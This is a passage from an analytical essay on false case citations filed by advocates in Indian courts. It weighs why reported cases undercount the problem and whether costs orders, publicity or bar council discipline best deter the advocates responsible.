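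The number of reported cases could rise even if advocates filed fewer false citations, because the July ruling gave editors a reason to cover them and opposing lawyers a reason to look for them. Coverage also focuses heavily on the higher courts. Omkara could afford a senior advocate and had hundreds of crores at stake, which made it worthwhile to check more than 100 authorities. A tenant or small trader in a district court usually has neither the money nor the time to do this, and a legal reporter is unlikely to be present if the judge notices a false citation. The known cases are therefore much better evidence of how judges react once someone has caught a false citation than of how often advocates file one.

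### Costs, publicity and discipline

Disciplinary proceedings might matter less if costs orders and embarrassment deter advocates faster. A judge who has seen the false citation knows how much time it wasted and can order payment in the same judgment, and other lawyers read about it the next day. The Bombay High Court dealt with Mohammed Yasin's missing case this way in January 2026.

*Deepak Raheja* shows weaknesses in this approach. More than ten months passed between the allegation and the judgment, almost as long as the year that the Advocates Act gives a state disciplinary committee to decide a complaint. The costs were then dropped because of a death unrelated to the advocate's conduct.

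Costs also tend to fall on the client instead of the advocate responsible. Raheja's side would have paid for authorities that its advocate-on-record had a duty to check, and taxpayers would have paid if the Madhya Pradesh High Court had ordered costs against the State. An angry client might change lawyers, but the order does not penalise the advocate directly. The amount can also be trivial for a large litigant. Rs 50,000, the sum Yasin owed, would be less than a hundred-thousandth of what Omkara claimed from GSTAAD Hotels, but it could be a serious punishment for a young advocate who had to pay it personally.

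Publicity has fallen on the wrong people too. The reports by Thyagarajan and caalley do not name the advocate-on-record, though caalley names Sundaram, who had to apologise for the filing. In the Madhya Pradesh case, both LiveLaw and Bar and Bench blamed the State in their headlines. An advocate who reads this coverage learns that false citations embarrass clients, governments and senior counsel, but not that the advocate who files them will be publicly identified.

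Judges could correct most of this without new rules by hearing the responsible advocate's explanation, then naming the advocate and ordering them to pay the opponent's wasted costs. This would probably deter careless lawyers sooner than a disciplinary case would. It would do less to stop an advocate who repeats the conduct in different courts, because each judge may see only one false citation and have no reason to suspect a pattern. A State Bar Council can compile the incidents and, if necessary, stop the advocate from practising, but only if judges or opponents report them.
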